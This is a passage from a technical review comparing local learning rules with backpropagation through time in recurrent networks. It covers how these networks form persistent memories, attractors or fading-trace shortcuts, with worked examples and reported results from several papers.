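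The truncated updates are still weaker than those of BPTT, especially for long memories. The equations imply that, when the input and output weights are already correct, the update that returns w to its correct value is (1−w²)/(1+w²) times as strong as under BPTT. This ratio is 98% at w = 0.1, 34% at w = 0.7 and 1% at w = 0.99. A network may therefore take a long time to learn a slow mode, even where truncation leads to the right solution.

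RFLO's resting points in this model are all correct solutions, with w equal to the teacher's value. A mode that settles has therefore learned the right persistence, which is clear evidence that local rules can learn more than shortcuts. Whether a mode settles depends partly on the signs of the output and feedback weights. Correct solutions are stable when the signs match and can be unstable when they differ. In one simulation with opposite signs, BPTT and one-step truncation quickly reached a nearby correct solution. RFLO moved away from that solution and, after a long detour, reached another in which the input and output weights had both changed sign. This cannot happen in the two-unit network with r = −1, because its input weight is fixed.

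Instability also appeared in simulations without the assumption of independent modes. Only 13 of 20 runs converged with RFLO, and 12 of 20 with e-prop, a related rule that keeps each unit's self-connection in the trace. All 20 runs converged with BPTT, and all 20 with one-step truncation. One-step truncation discards more of the past than e-prop does, so random feedback probably contributed more to the failures than the missing history did.

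Williams and colleagues also prove that RFLO limits what a linear network can learn. Each weight change is the error arriving at the receiving unit multiplied by a trace, and in a linear network the trace depends only on the sending unit. With one output, the error arriving at each unit is the output error multiplied by that unit's feedback weight. The total change to W is then a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank 1. With o outputs, the rank is at most o.

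This bound on rank limits the number of separate memories more than how long a memory can last. Starting from weights near zero, a rank-1 change can create one mode with any decay rate, including zero, but cannot create several modes with different rates. When Williams and colleagues trained single-output networks on a teacher with a range of timescales, RFLO and one-step truncation produced weight changes of about rank 1, e-prop's changes had a higher rank, and BPTT's had the highest. Networks with higher-rank changes tended to perform better. The bound need not hold in a nonlinear network, because the trace also depends on the receiving unit.

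Williams and colleagues note a limit to their result that applies to any general claim about locality. One-step truncation cannot assign credit across several steps, so if it does nearly as well as BPTT on problems with independent modes, those problems do not require such credit assignment, however long their memories. Whether a local gradient rule finds the recurrent solution therefore depends on both the rule and how the units that hold the memory connect to the error.

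### What a Hebbian rule stores

If Brownell's rule was Hebbian, the explanation has to start with the order of the patterns in training. Suppose a rule changes the connection from unit j to unit i in proportion to j's activity at one step times i's activity at the next. Take four units and two patterns, A = (1, 1, −1, −1) and B = (1, −1, 1, −1). The overlap of two patterns is the average product of their corresponding entries, which is 1 for each pattern with itself and 0 for A with B.

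After training on A followed by B, the weight from j to i is BᵢAⱼ/4. These weights multiply B by the state's overlap with A, so a network that starts in A moves to B. B's overlap with A is 0, so the activity vanishes on the next step, and the network holds the right answer for only one step. The learning rule used no error signal and stored the only pair in the training data.

Now suppose training shows B for one more step. The rule then also stores the pair B–B by adding BᵢBⱼ/4 to each weight. State A still leads to B, but B now reproduces itself indefinitely. With the same rule, the network has learned to move to the target and hold it, only because the target stayed on for longer.

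The general theory uses the same two ingredients. In a Hopfield network, the standard model of associative memory, terms that link a pattern to itself give symmetric weights, and the activity settles into a stored pattern. Terms that link each pattern to the next give asymmetric weights. With asymmetric weights, the activity no longer has to settle and can follow a sequence, as *Beyond Fixed Points* (2026) explains. *Robust computation with rhythmic spike patterns* (2019) traces Hebbian networks of this kind to work by Shun-ichi Amari in 1972. These networks move to a new pattern at every step when all their units update together.

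Adding error correction alone leaves the rule storing associations between consecutive patterns. *Sequential Memory with Temporal Predictive Coding* (Tang, Barron and Bogacz, 2023) uses a local rule that multiplies the error in predicting the next pattern by the activity in the previous one. This rule handles similar patterns better than one without error correction, but its loss still measures only the prediction from one pattern to the next. When the network continues from its own recalled patterns instead of the true ones, errors can build up, and the stored patterns are not guaranteed to be attractors.

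Brownell's task is harder than the example with A and B because the network must both reach and leave every digit. Suppose each pattern supports itself with strength 1 and its successor with strength λ. If the units take only the values 1 and −1 and the patterns barely overlap, the stronger term determines the next state. The network therefore stays in the same pattern if λ is below 1 and moves to the next one at every step if λ is above 1. Training that holds every pattern for five steps stores four self-links for each transition, so λ is 1/4 and the network stays where it is unless something else moves it.

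Sompolinsky and Kanter (1986), in *Temporal association in asymmetric neural networks*, made a network hold each pattern before moving to the next by giving the asymmetric connections a slow response. Chaudhry, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2023), in *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory*, explain that fast synapses respond to the current pattern and stabilise it, while slow synapses respond to an average of recent activity and drive the network towards the next pattern. Just after a move, the average still consists mostly of the previous pattern, so the slow synapses drive the network towards the current pattern and help to hold it there. As the current pattern fills the average, they begin to drive the network towards the next one. With λ = 2 and a plain average over a fixed window, the network moves when the current pattern has filled three quarters of the window.

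*Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026) uses a similar division, with symmetric couplings for the patterns and separate asymmetric ones for their order.

If λ is too small, the network never leaves a pattern, and if it is too large, the network moves on before the pattern has stabilised. Interference between stored patterns makes the timing harder to get right. Chaudhry and colleagues tried to store 40 patterns in 100 units, with each pattern lasting five steps. The 1986 design failed, as expected, because it can store only about 0.1 patterns per unit. Squaring the overlaps, which reduces interference, restored the correct order, but the network still did not stay in each pattern for the required time. Raising the overlaps to the tenth power restored both the order and the timing. In this test, holding each pattern was harder than producing the right sequence, but the weights came from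 a formula, so the result does not show which of the two a network would learn first.

In Brownell's training, phase A should have linked each digit to itself, and phase C then linked each digit to its successor. The search program set the learning rate for the transitions, which would affect the balance between the two kinds of link much as λ does. Settings that favoured the successor links or weakened the self-links could produce a bump that arrives and then fades.

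The same account would explain the failure to learn steps in both directions. If the +1 and −1 links share one set of weights, a network resting at 5 is pushed towards both 4 and 6. It stays at 5 if the pushes cancel, but if the links in one direction are slightly stronger, the network moves that way. Brownell reports both outcomes.

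## Do networks trained by local rules generalise worse?

The terms that a local rule leaves out matter only if they change the solution that training reaches. One way to check is to train the same network on the same task with a local rule and with BPTT, then compare the two trained networks on unseen data. *Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) appears to be the first systematic comparison of this kind.

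The three local rules tested were RFLO, e-prop with exact instead of random feedback, and MDGL, which adds signals sent between units. The three tasks were sequential MNIST, in which the network classifies a handwritten digit that arrives in pieces; pattern generation, in which it produces a set output over time; and delayed match-to-sample, in which it sees one item, waits, and reports whether a second item matches.

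All the rules reached mostly comparable accuracy on the training data. On all three tasks, the local rules had larger generalisation gaps (training accuracy minus test accuracy) than BPTT, and their gaps varied more between runs with different starting weights.

By this measure, networks trained by local rules do generalise worse. But the measure covers only ordinary generalisation to new examples, and it could miss a shortcut completely. A network that relies on a fading trace has no gap if the training and test data use the same delay, while a network with a perfect attractor could have a large gap if it misclassified unfamiliar handwriting. Liu, Ghosh and colleagues were not looking for shortcut dynamics, so their result does not show how many of the networks relied on transients.

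### Sharp minima and small steps

Liu, Ghosh and colleagues connect the larger gaps to the curvature of the loss. Training ends near a minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly if the minimum is flat but a lot if it is sharp. New data shift the loss surface a little, which raises the loss more at a sharp minimum. Sharpness is usually measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Training with the local rules moved quickly into regions of high curvature, and networks with higher curvature tended to have larger gaps, though the correlation was loose despite being statistically significant.

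Their explanation depends on how far each update moves along the true gradient. Let g be the exact gradient and ĝ the local rule's estimate. The estimate can be split into a part along g and an error e at right angles to it:

ĝ = ρg + e, where ρ = (ĝ·g)/(g·g)

ρ is how far the local rule moves along the exact gradient, as a fraction of how far BPTT moves at the same learning rate. Liu, Ghosh and colleagues observed values between 0.02 and 0.3. In the two-unit network from the previous section, the exact gradients were −0.22 and −1.38 and the one-step gradients were −0.22 and 0, so ρ = 0.22²/(0.22² + 1.38²), or about 0.025, which is near the low end of that range.

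Their theorem covers a network with a single output, one training example and a squared error at the last step only. If training converges to zero error with learning rate η, the largest curvature λ satisfies

- for BPTT: λ < 1/η
- for an approximate rule: λ < 1/(|ρ|η)

This happens because, near the minimum, each update multiplies the remaining output error by about 1 − ρηλ, with ρ = 1 for BPTT. When ηλ is large, each BPTT update overshoots the minimum and leaves a larger error than before, so BPTT cannot settle there. A small ρ shortens the step, so the approximate rule can settle at sharper minima.

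If η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the theorem's bounds on curvature are 100 for BPTT and 1,000 for the local rule. At a minimum with a curvature of 400, BPTT multiplies the error by 1 − 4 = −3 at every update, so training moves away from the minimum. The local rule multiplies it by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so training converges. The standard condition for convergence, that this factor lies between −1 and 1, would give bounds of 2/η and 2/(ρη), so the theorem's constants look too strict by a factor of two, but the ratio between the bounds is the same.

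The theorem limits which minima a rule can settle in but doesn't determine which ones it will find. Liu, Ghosh and colleagues provided stronger evidence by multiplying BPTT's updates by ρ, so that its progress along the gradient matched e-prop's. The curvature then followed e-prop's closely, and generalisation got worse. Much of the disadvantage therefore seems to come from small steps, which would also affect BPTT with a low learning rate.

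Raising the local rule's learning rate does not solve the problem, because it also enlarges the error e. If ρ = 0.1 and e is half as long as g, a tenfold increase matches BPTT's progress but makes the error five times as long as g. When Liu, Ghosh and colleagues scaled up e-prop in this way, the numbers in the simulation overflowed. They suggest starting with a high learning rate and lowering it later.

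A flat minimum does not always give a persistent memory, though. In the two-unit network, every solution with zero training error has v·w⁵ = 1 and a curvature of w¹⁰ + 25/w². The curvature is 39 for the shortcut at w = 0.8 and 26 for the persistent solution at w = 1. The flattest solution, at w = 1.14, has a curvature of 23, but its trace grows over time and its output at the longer delay is 1.96 instead of 1. A preference for flat minima would steer training away from the shortcut here, but it would also favour a growing trace over a persistent one.

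### Similar dynamics at equal accuracy

A later comparison found much less difference between the rules. In *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025) trained networks with e-prop and BPTT and compared their activity with recordings from monkeys. One task was to reproduce muscle activity during reaching, and the other was to make decisions in which the relevant information depended on the context. Their main measure, the Procrustes distance, is the angle that remains after one set of activity patterns is rotated to fit another as closely as possible. It is 0 when the two sets have the same shape.

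They compared the rules at equal accuracy and also varied the initial gain, a multiplier on the starting recurrent and readout weights. The distances from the neural data on the reaching task were:

| Initial gain | BPTT | e-prop | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.529 |
| 1.0 | 0.398 | 0.407 | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | 0.428 | 0.432 | 0.508 |

Changing the learning rule altered the distance by at most 0.014, while changing the gain altered it by up to 0.063. Changing the architecture could also have a larger effect than changing the rule. None of the differences between rules in the table was statistically significant, but with four random seeds per condition, the test could easily miss a small difference. On a third set of recordings, the difference between rules was larger, with distances of 0.395 for BPTT and 0.442 for e-prop, compared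 with 0.538 for untrained networks.

Liu, Yang and Cueva also used Dynamical Similarity Analysis, which compares how activity changes over time instead of the shape it traces out. Again, e-prop and BPTT produced similar networks. The networks were more similar when BPTT used a lower learning rate, which fits the earlier finding about small steps.

The two comparisons are compatible because networks can have similar activity on the trials they were trained for and still perform differently on new ones. Comparing networks at matched accuracy also excludes tasks that a local rule cannot learn, and Liu, Yang and Cueva note that e-prop performs poorly on some tasks and usually needs more training. Similar dynamics also do not rule out shortcuts, since two networks that take the same shortcut would count as similar.

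In *Learning rule influences recurrent network representations but not attractor structure*, McMahan, Kleinman and Kao found that, on decision-making tasks, the learning rule affected the geometry of the networks' activity but not the arrangement of their attractors. If local rules generally tended to miss attractors, that should have shown up in these networks.

### Giving every unit a target

The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) distinguishes temporal credit assignment from spatial credit assignment, which concerns the weights' effects within one time step. Local rules have the most trouble with temporal credit assignment. Some successful models avoid it by giving each recurrent unit its own target.

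Alemi, Baldassi and colleagues (2015), in *A Three-Threshold Learning Rule Approaches the Maximal Capacity of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this approach to store random patterns in a network of on–off units. During training, a strong outside input forces every unit into its correct state for the pattern. The rule then adjusts the connections from active units according to the receiving unit's total input, v:

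- if v is between θ₀ and θ, the connections weaken
- if v is between θ and θ₁, they strengthen
- otherwise, they stay the same

Here θ is the input a unit needs to switch on, and θ₀ and θ₁ are equally far below and above it.

Suppose half the units are on in each pattern. The outside input, together with the inhibition it causes, adds 10 to the total for a unit that should be on and subtracts 10 for a unit that should be off. Let θ = 0, θ₀ = −11 and θ₁ = 11. If a unit should be on but receives −3 from the rest of the network, its total is 7, so its active connections strengthen. They keep strengthening at later presentations until the rest of the network supplies at least 1, when the total reaches at least 11 and learning stops. The unit would then stay on without the outside input, with a margin of at least 1 against noise.

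The rule needs no error signal from the output and doesn't need to trace anything back through time. If every unit's recurrent input reproduces its current state for one step, it will do so at every later step, so the pattern is a fixed point. Alemi and colleagues checked this directly by letting the network run freely from noisy versions of the patterns, without the strong input. A network that had learned only a transient would fail this test.

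The rule also stores many patterns. A Hopfield network with the standard Hebbian rule can store about 0.138 random patterns per unit, while the theoretical maximum for a fully connected network of on–off units is 2 per unit. The plastic connections in Alemi and colleagues' network cannot have negative weights, and the network's capacity was close to the maximum calculated for its constraints. A larger margin makes the memories more resistant to noise but reduces the number the network can store.

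The fly-compass model of Vafidis and colleagues applies the same principle to a continuous attractor, with vision supplying the correct activity for each head-direction unit. In both models, the teaching signal reaches the units that must hold the memory and specifies their correct state. This avoids most of the difficulty in the two-unit example, where the only error arrived at a different unit after the delay. These models show that local rules can build attractors, but not that they can do so when the only feedback is an error at the output.

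### Making the local gradient exact

A local rule can also learn from a late error if its eligibility traces last long enough. *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time* (2019), an early paper on e-prop, reports that e-prop learned a task with a delay and that its traces lasted through the delay. An e-prop trace follows only influence that passes through a unit's own state, so it lasts only if something in that unit changes slowly.

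Zucchet, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Online learning of long-range dependencies*, designed a network in which a unit's own state is the only route through time within a layer. The units in a layer do not connect to one another. Each one follows

h(t+1) = λ·h(t) + B·x(t+1)

where λ sets how much of its state the unit keeps and B weights the input. The unit also carries a trace of how a change to λ would have affected its current state:

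e(t+1) = λ·e(t) + h(t)

For the one-unit example with λ = 0.8, this gives e(5) = 5 × 0.8⁴ = 2.05, exactly the factor in the full gradient. The two match because no influence travels through other units in the layer. Unlike RFLO's trace, this trace lasts as long as the memory does.

The networks get most of their computing power from several such layers with nonlinear connections between them. Between layers, the method uses backpropagation at the current step, so it is strictly local only within a layer. It also ignores how a lower layer's activity affects the memory of higher layers at later steps. The gradient is therefore exact for the last recurrent layer and approximate for the ones below.

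Zucchet and colleagues tested the design on a copy task in which the network sees 20 patterns of seven bits each and must then reproduce them. They compared it with a linear network that had the same number of units and parameters but full connections within each layer. Both networks had four layers. The final training losses were as follows, where anything below about 0.05 means perfect recall:

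| Training method | Independent units | Fully connected units |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Traces through each unit's own state | 0.008 | 0.58 |
| BPTT | 0.000008 | 0.0001 |

Training with the traces solved the task when units were independent but barely helped when they were fully connected, although BPTT could train both networks. Few units started with |λ| close to 1, so training had to create more long-lasting memories. This result shows that a method closely related to RFLO can build memory when the architecture suits it, whereas Marschall and colleagues suggested that RFLO mainly learns to read traces that already exist.

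The method also came close to BPTT on harder tasks. When classifying colour images one pixel at a time, it reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for BPTT and 58.2% for the one-step gradient. On film reviews up to 4,000 bytes long, the method, BPTT and the one-step gradient reached 86.5%, 87.7% and 83.5% respectively.

A linear unit with λ = 1 holds its value but does not correct disturbances, so these networks have long memories but lack the noise correction of Alemi and colleagues' attractors. The copy results are also training losses, so they do not show whether the memories would last through a delay longer than the one used in training.

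### Recent results on long dependencies

*Generalizing E-prop to Deep Networks* (Millidge, 2025) addresses the approximation between layers by adding traces that follow each weight's influence upwards through the layers as well as forwards in time. The paper derives the method mathematically but reports no experiments, and Millidge calls performance on realistic tasks with long contexts an open question. A practical problem is that the gradient information collects at the top layer and must somehow get back to the weights it concerns.

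Potter and Rhodes (2026) provide experimental evidence in *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding*. They started from temporal predictive coding, the local rule that Tang and colleagues used for sequence memory. This rule treats the previous hidden state as fixed, so it assigns credit through time as a one-step gradient does. Potter and Rhodes added the table M(t) from real-time recurrent learning, which carries forward the effects of earlier uses of the weights.

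In their first test, a network had to repeat each of 30 digits ten steps after seeing it. The original rule and the one-step gradient both scored about 40%, while the extended rule and BPTT scored 99.99%. The sequence lasted 40 steps, ten of which required a blank. If the score included those ten steps, a network that got the blanks right and guessed the digits would score 33%, so the one-step methods had learned very little.

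This first result does not show that a local rule is enough. The network's 128 units were fully connected, so the table for its recurrent weights had about two million entries, and updating it required information from across the network. For larger tasks, Potter and Rhodes followed Zucchet and colleagues and switched to units that are independent within a layer, which makes the table small and lets each unit keep its own part.

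| Task and measure | Original rule | Extended rule | BPTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, bits per character (lower is better) | 2.020 | 1.865 | 1.864 |
| English–French translation, BLEU score (higher is better) | 4.75 | 20.23 | 20.29 |
| Predicting a drone's flight, position error in metres (lower is better) | 0.556 | 0.506 | 0.505 |

The translation figures come from a single run of each method. The drone result is the most relevant to generalisation, because Potter and Rhodes trained the networks on three kinds of flight path and tested them on a fourth. The extended rule did as well as BPTT on this out-of-distribution test.

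Potter and Rhodes also describe how a teaching signal can hide poor dynamics. Predictive coding uses the target to correct the hidden state at each step. If training passes the corrected state to the next step, the corrections keep repairing the network's mistakes, so there is less pressure on the recurrent weights to produce good states unaided. The network may then perform badly when the corrections stop. Potter and Rhodes avoided this by passing on the network's own prediction and using the corrected state only to calculate the weight changes. Under Alemi and colleagues' rule, outside input does hold every unit in the correct state during training, but the rule avoids the problem by changing the weights until the recurrent input could hold the units there alone.

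## Does training with the full gradient also prefer the shortcut?

Brownell sometimes blames shortcuts on gradient descent in general, not just on local learning. BPTT is the cleanest test of that broader claim because it uses the full gradient. On standard memory tasks, it usually produces attractors, and some neuroscientists see this lack of variety as a problem. The results are more mixed on tasks that a fading trace could also solve.

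### Forty networks with the same solution

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks of 128 units on three common neuroscience tasks:

- In context-dependent integration, the network receives two noisy inputs and a cue, and must output a running total of the cued input while ignoring the other.
- In the 3-bit flip-flop, upward and downward pulses arrive at random on three channels, and each of three outputs must show the direction of the latest pulse on its channel.
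- In MemoryPro, the network sees an angle, remembers it for between 10 and 80 steps, and reports it when a signal switches off.

They trained 40 networks on each task, using ten random seeds at each of four scales of starting recurrent weights. The scales ranged from almost no recurrent connections to ones strong enough to make an untrained network chaotic.

On the integration task, all 40 networks formed two line attractors, one for each context, and the position along each line represented the running total. The standard solution also appeared on the other tasks. Flip-flop networks stored each of the eight output combinations at its own stable fixed point, and MemoryPro networks held the angle on a ring attractor.

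To get other solutions, Qian and Pehlevan had to penalise similarity. They trained a new network with an extra loss term that measured how well a linear map could reconstruct the first network's activity from the new network's. The term ignored the activity that drives the output, because any two networks that give the right answer must share it. If the term had instead measured how well the first network's activity predicted the new network's, the new network could have kept the old solution and reduced the penalty by adding irrelevant activity. Reconstructing the first network's activity from the new network's detects the old solution even when irrelevant activity is added. A third network was then penalised for resembling either of the first two.

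The penalised networks stored memories in activity that kept changing. In MemoryPro, the first penalised network had no ring of fixed points. Its activity rotated during the delay, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated with it.

Standard networks usually did better under the training conditions, but neither type was consistently better on the out-of-distribution tests. On integration, the second penalised network did moderately better than the standard ones when the input was very noisy, and it also handled longer trials. It had a similar advantage on the flip-flop at high noise, where most networks otherwise performed almost identically. On MemoryPro, the first penalised network was clearly better when the noise was high and the memory period took up most of the trial, but clearly worse when the memory period was short. The second penalised network was never better than the standard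 ones on this task. Luck could explain some of these wins, since there were two penalised networks per task and many test conditions. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the usual attractor is the most robust solution under every change.

All 40 networks learned line attractors, which is good evidence against a universal default, but these tasks leave little room for a shortcut. The loss covers every step, so it rises as soon as a running total starts to fade. On a flip-flop channel with a 10% chance of a pulse at each step, about one gap in eight lasts more than 20 steps. MemoryPro varies the delay. A fairer test of the default would use a task that a network can solve perfectly with a fading trace.

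### A task that a fading trace can solve

The pulse-recall task in Qian and Pehlevan's 2026 analysis meets this requirement, because only the output after the delay τ counts. If b holds the input weights, W the recurrent weights and c the readout weights, the linear network solves the task when

g(τ) = cᵀ exp((W − I)τ) b = 1

The input weights turn the pulse into a starting state, the exponential carries that state forward by τ, and the readout converts it into an output. The gain g(τ) is the size of that output for a pulse of size 1. Time is measured in multiples of a unit's own time constant, so without recurrent connections the activity falls to 37% of its starting value after one time constant.

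Suppose only one pattern of activity, or mode, carries the memory. Recurrent feedback of strength w slows its decay to a rate of 1 − w. With a readout of length 1, the input weight has to be e^((1−w)τ) to make up for the decay, so the sum of the squared input and recurrent weights is

w² + e^(2(1−w)τ)

At a delay of 10, a network with no feedback needs an input weight of about 22,000, so the sum of squared weights is about 485 million. A recurrent weight w very close to 1 replaces most of that amplification, and the sum is then about 2. Splitting the amplification between the input and the readout, and counting both weights, changes the sum to 44,000 without feedback and 3 with it.

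The advantage disappears at short delays. At τ = 0.5, the smallest sum for a single mode is 1.84, at w = 0.69, so a leaky memory has a slightly smaller sum than a persistent one. This changes at τ = 1. For longer delays, Qian and Pehlevan prove that no stable network of any size or structure can have a sum below 2. Adding more modes doesn't help, because each mode requires its own weights.

Finding the cheapest solution is a separate matter from showing that it exists. When training starts from small weights, the input, readout and recurrent weights quickly line up along one direction. The equations then keep w equal to τ/2 times the squared input weight, and training stops when

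(2w/τ) e^((w−1)τ) = 1

Solving this for several delays gives:

| Training delay τ | Feedback w after training | Output at τ | Output at 2τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 1 | 4.36 |

Only a delay of 2 produces a persistent mode. At shorter delays the trace fades, and at longer ones it grows. Qian and Pehlevan obtain the persistent solution for long delays by preventing w from rising above 1. Without that limit, training with the exact gradient produces a different shortcut, which gives the right answer at the training delay but an answer more than four times too large at twice the delay. Its growing trace is the opposite of the fading impulse that Brownell describes, but both fail because the loss measures the output only once.

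Growth does less harm in a nonlinear network. If a unit's output levels off, feedback slightly above 1 pushes the activity away from zero until it reaches a ceiling, leaving two stable states, one positive and one negative. Such a network can remember which of two stimuli it saw, but not a graded quantity. Qian and Pehlevan trained nonlinear networks to remember a stimulus of +1 or −1 under a strong penalty on weights, and found that the networks stored the two stimuli at separate stable fixed points.

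Another experiment was less favourable to the full gradient. Qian and Pehlevan trained nonlinear networks to match activity from the motor cortex of mice that saw a left or right cue, waited for a fixed delay and responded to a "go" signal. On test trials where the signal came late or never came, only networks trained with internal noise held their choice. So BPTT with a fixed delay and no noise produced memories that failed when the delay grew. The targets also included activity that ramped up towards the response, which may have made a steady memory harder to learn.

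### Do shortcuts save effort?

Brownell explains the default by arguing that a shortcut saves the effort of building recurrent weights. If effort means the size of the weights, the recall task supports this only for delays below about one time constant. Brownell's short scoring regime may well fall in that range, because it rewards an impulse that arrives at once, so the effective delay can be close to zero. For longer delays, building the recurrent weight takes less effort than the shortcut.

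Energy use, approximated by total squared activity, is another possible measure. With the length of the readout fixed, a simple fading trace uses more energy during the delay than a steady one, as in the one-unit example. At a delay of 10, a persistent mode uses 10 units. The single mode that uses the least energy over all time starts at an activity of 1.65 and fades to 1 by the readout, using 17 units during the delay and 10 afterwards. It uses less energy than a persistent mode only after the response, when the persistent mode would stay active until something cleared it.

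Large reductions in activity require many modes. For a given network and readout, let m(τ) be the reciprocal of the smallest total activity that allows recall after a delay τ. Qian and Pehlevan show that m(τ) never increases with the delay, and that summing m over N perpendicular readout directions and integrating over all delays gives exactly N. Therefore, m(τ) can't exceed N/τ at any delay, and the activity can't be less than τ/N. For 100 units and a delay of 10, the activity must be at least 0.1.

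A chain of units that each amplify the signal as they pass it on comes close to this limit. The best chain decays at a rate of N/τ, which is 10 here, ten times the rate of a single unit by itself. As the amplification at each link increases, the total activity approaches πτ/N, or 0.31, about one ninetieth of the total for the best single mode.

The chain needs much larger weights than the persistent mode and is far more sensitive to noise. If each link is twice as strong as the decay, the chain's squared recurrent weights add up to about 48,000, compared with 1 for the persistent mode. A disturbance near the start of the chain passes through almost every amplifying link before it reaches the output. The output's calculated total sensitivity to disturbances is about 10⁵⁷ for this chain, compared with 10 for the persistent mode over the delay.

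Less extreme networks can balance activity against noise sensitivity. When Qian and Pehlevan also penalised noise sensitivity, activity no longer vanished during the delay. With a noise penalty of 0.01 and almost no penalty on weights, their approximation gives a total activity of 1 and a sensitivity of 100 at a delay of 10. Activity is a tenth of the persistent mode's, and sensitivity is ten times higher. A penalty on weights also limits the length of the best chain. They estimate that the penalty must fall by a factor of 16 for that length to double.

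Saving energy is therefore a poor explanation for Brownell's fading impulses. The networks that save the most have large, carefully arranged recurrent weights, which a shortcut is supposed to avoid. A local rule can easily favour small weights by letting every connection decay a little, but Qian and Pehlevan say it's less clear how such a rule would build a chain.

### How the memory gets longer during training

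If training stops too soon, a network that would have developed a lasting memory can still have a fading one. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, worked out how the memory's timescale changes during training. Their networks receive noise and must output a running total of it in which older input fades at a chosen rate.

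When training starts from small weights, learning has two phases. In the first, the input and readout weights line up and grow, and a single eigenvalue of the recurrent weights separates from the rest. This eigenvalue is the strength of feedback for one mode, like w above. In the second phase, it moves towards the value that gives the required rate of forgetting. If the eigenvalue is 1 − c, the memory decays at rate c and has a time constant of 1/c. For a network of N units, the N(N + 2) changing parameters reduce to two, the forgetting rate and the shared size of the input and readout weights.

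An even simpler version fixes the input and readout weights at their final size and sets a target of almost no forgetting. After training for a time s, the forgetting rate is

c(s) = (c(0)³ − 9s/2)^(1/3)

until it reaches zero. Starting with no recurrent feedback, so that c(0) = 1, the memory develops as follows:

| Share of training time completed | Forgetting rate c | Memory time constant | Trace left after a delay of 10 |
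|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.005% |
| 50% | 0.79 | 1.3 | 0.04% |
| 90% | 0.46 | 2.2 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.22 | 4.6 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 0.10 | 10 | 37% |
| 100% | 0 | unlimited | 100% |

After 90% of the training time, the memory lasts only about twice as long as at the start. Nearly all the improvement comes at the end, because the same small change in c affects the memory's duration much more when c is small. Someone who stopped at 90% could easily conclude that gradient descent had converged to a fading trace. Bordelon and colleagues offer the formula as a minimal model of the long plateaus and sudden improvements that others have observed in recurrent networks.

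The single mode appears only when the starting weights are small. Large random weights give the network many timescales before training begins, and BPTT may just combine them. In one example, the target eigenvalue was 0.7, the starting eigenvalues filled a disc of radius 0.98, and none of them visibly moved during training. Bordelon and colleagues prove, for very large networks, that this kind of learning works if the target lies within the disc. If the target memory is longer than any the starting weights provide, the recurrent weights have to change.

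This is close to what Marschall and colleagues suggested about RFLO, that it learns to read existing traces instead of building memory. The full gradient can do the same when the existing traces are good enough, but it can also create a longer timescale when they aren't. The preference for a single slow mode comes from gradient descent and the small starting weights. The task doesn't require one, since Bordelon and colleagues show that a chain can match the same target with an error that shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer.

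### Noise can shorten a memory

Internal noise helped Qian and Pehlevan's motor-cortex networks hold their choices, but noise can also work against persistence. Vastola and Rajan (2026) show this in *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics*, where they add noise inside the kind of linear network that Bordelon and colleagues studied.

When the input and readout weights are fixed at 1, the best forgetting rate is

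c = c* √(1+σ²) / (2 − √(1+σ²))

where c* is the rate that the task asks for and σ² is the strength of the internal noise relative to the input. If the noise is as strong as the input, the best network forgets 2.4 times too fast. At three times the strength of the input, no finite rate is best, and training pushes the network to forget as fast as it can. A persistent mode accumulates noise along with the signal, so forgetting sooner reduces the total error even though it distorts the memory.

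Training the input and readout weights as well can avoid this compromise. The input weights grow and the readout weights shrink, which reduces the noise in the output without changing the signal, and the memory reaches the intended length. But if training also penalises large input and readout weights, the best solution when there is enough noise is to output zero.

Noise probably helped the motor-cortex networks because they are nonlinear and can hold a choice at a stable fixed point, which corrects small disturbances in a way that a linear mode cannot.

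### Slow passages and repeating cycles

BPTT does produce transients when a task requires the state to change during the delay. *Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) analyses such a task, in which the output must switch from 0 to 1 at a time T. The network can time the switch with a ghost, a region that remains after a stable and an unstable fixed point have merged and disappeared. The state slows down as it passes through this region but does not stop.

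Near a ghost, the dynamics reduce to one equation:

dx/dt = r + x²

If r is positive, there is no fixed point, and a state starting at x = 0 escapes after time π/(2√r). Switching at T therefore requires r to be about 2.47/T², which is 0.0247 for a delay of 10 and 0.000247 for a delay of 100.

Long delays make this solution hard to learn, because tiny changes in r have large effects. Lowering r by 0.0001 delays a switch from time 10 to 10.02, but it delays a switch at time 100 to about 130. In the second case, lowering r by 0.0003 makes it negative, so the two fixed points reappear, the state never escapes, and the output stays at 0. Small changes to r then barely affect the output, so the gradient nearly vanishes and training gets stuck. Dinc and colleagues call this a no-learning zone. They find that the highest learning rate that avoids such failures falls as a power of the delay, and that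 in simple networks ghosts form before the sudden drops in loss.

A repeating cycle is easier to learn than slow drift when delays are long. Kurtkaya and colleagues' networks solved a delayed-response task either by drifting slowly or by cycling. In their simplest models, doubling the delay lowers the highest workable learning rate by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow drift, but only 4 to 8 for a cycle. One network formed a line of slow points early in training and later replaced it with a cycle.

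To see whether this pattern held more widely, they trained more than 35,000 networks, most of them on a task with two cues. The network received one cue, waited for a fixed delay and then activated the matching output. Slow drift appeared mainly at short delays and low learning rates, while cycles were more common at longer delays. Above a certain learning rate the networks learned nothing, and this limit fell by a factor of about 5 each time the delay doubled.

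In a slightly changed task, where the output also had to return to 0 after the response, the networks that learned the task used cycles, and doubling the delay lowered the workable learning rate by a factor of only about 3. So the solution the full gradient finds can depend on the learning rate and on what happens after the response, neither of which affects how long the network must remember the cue.

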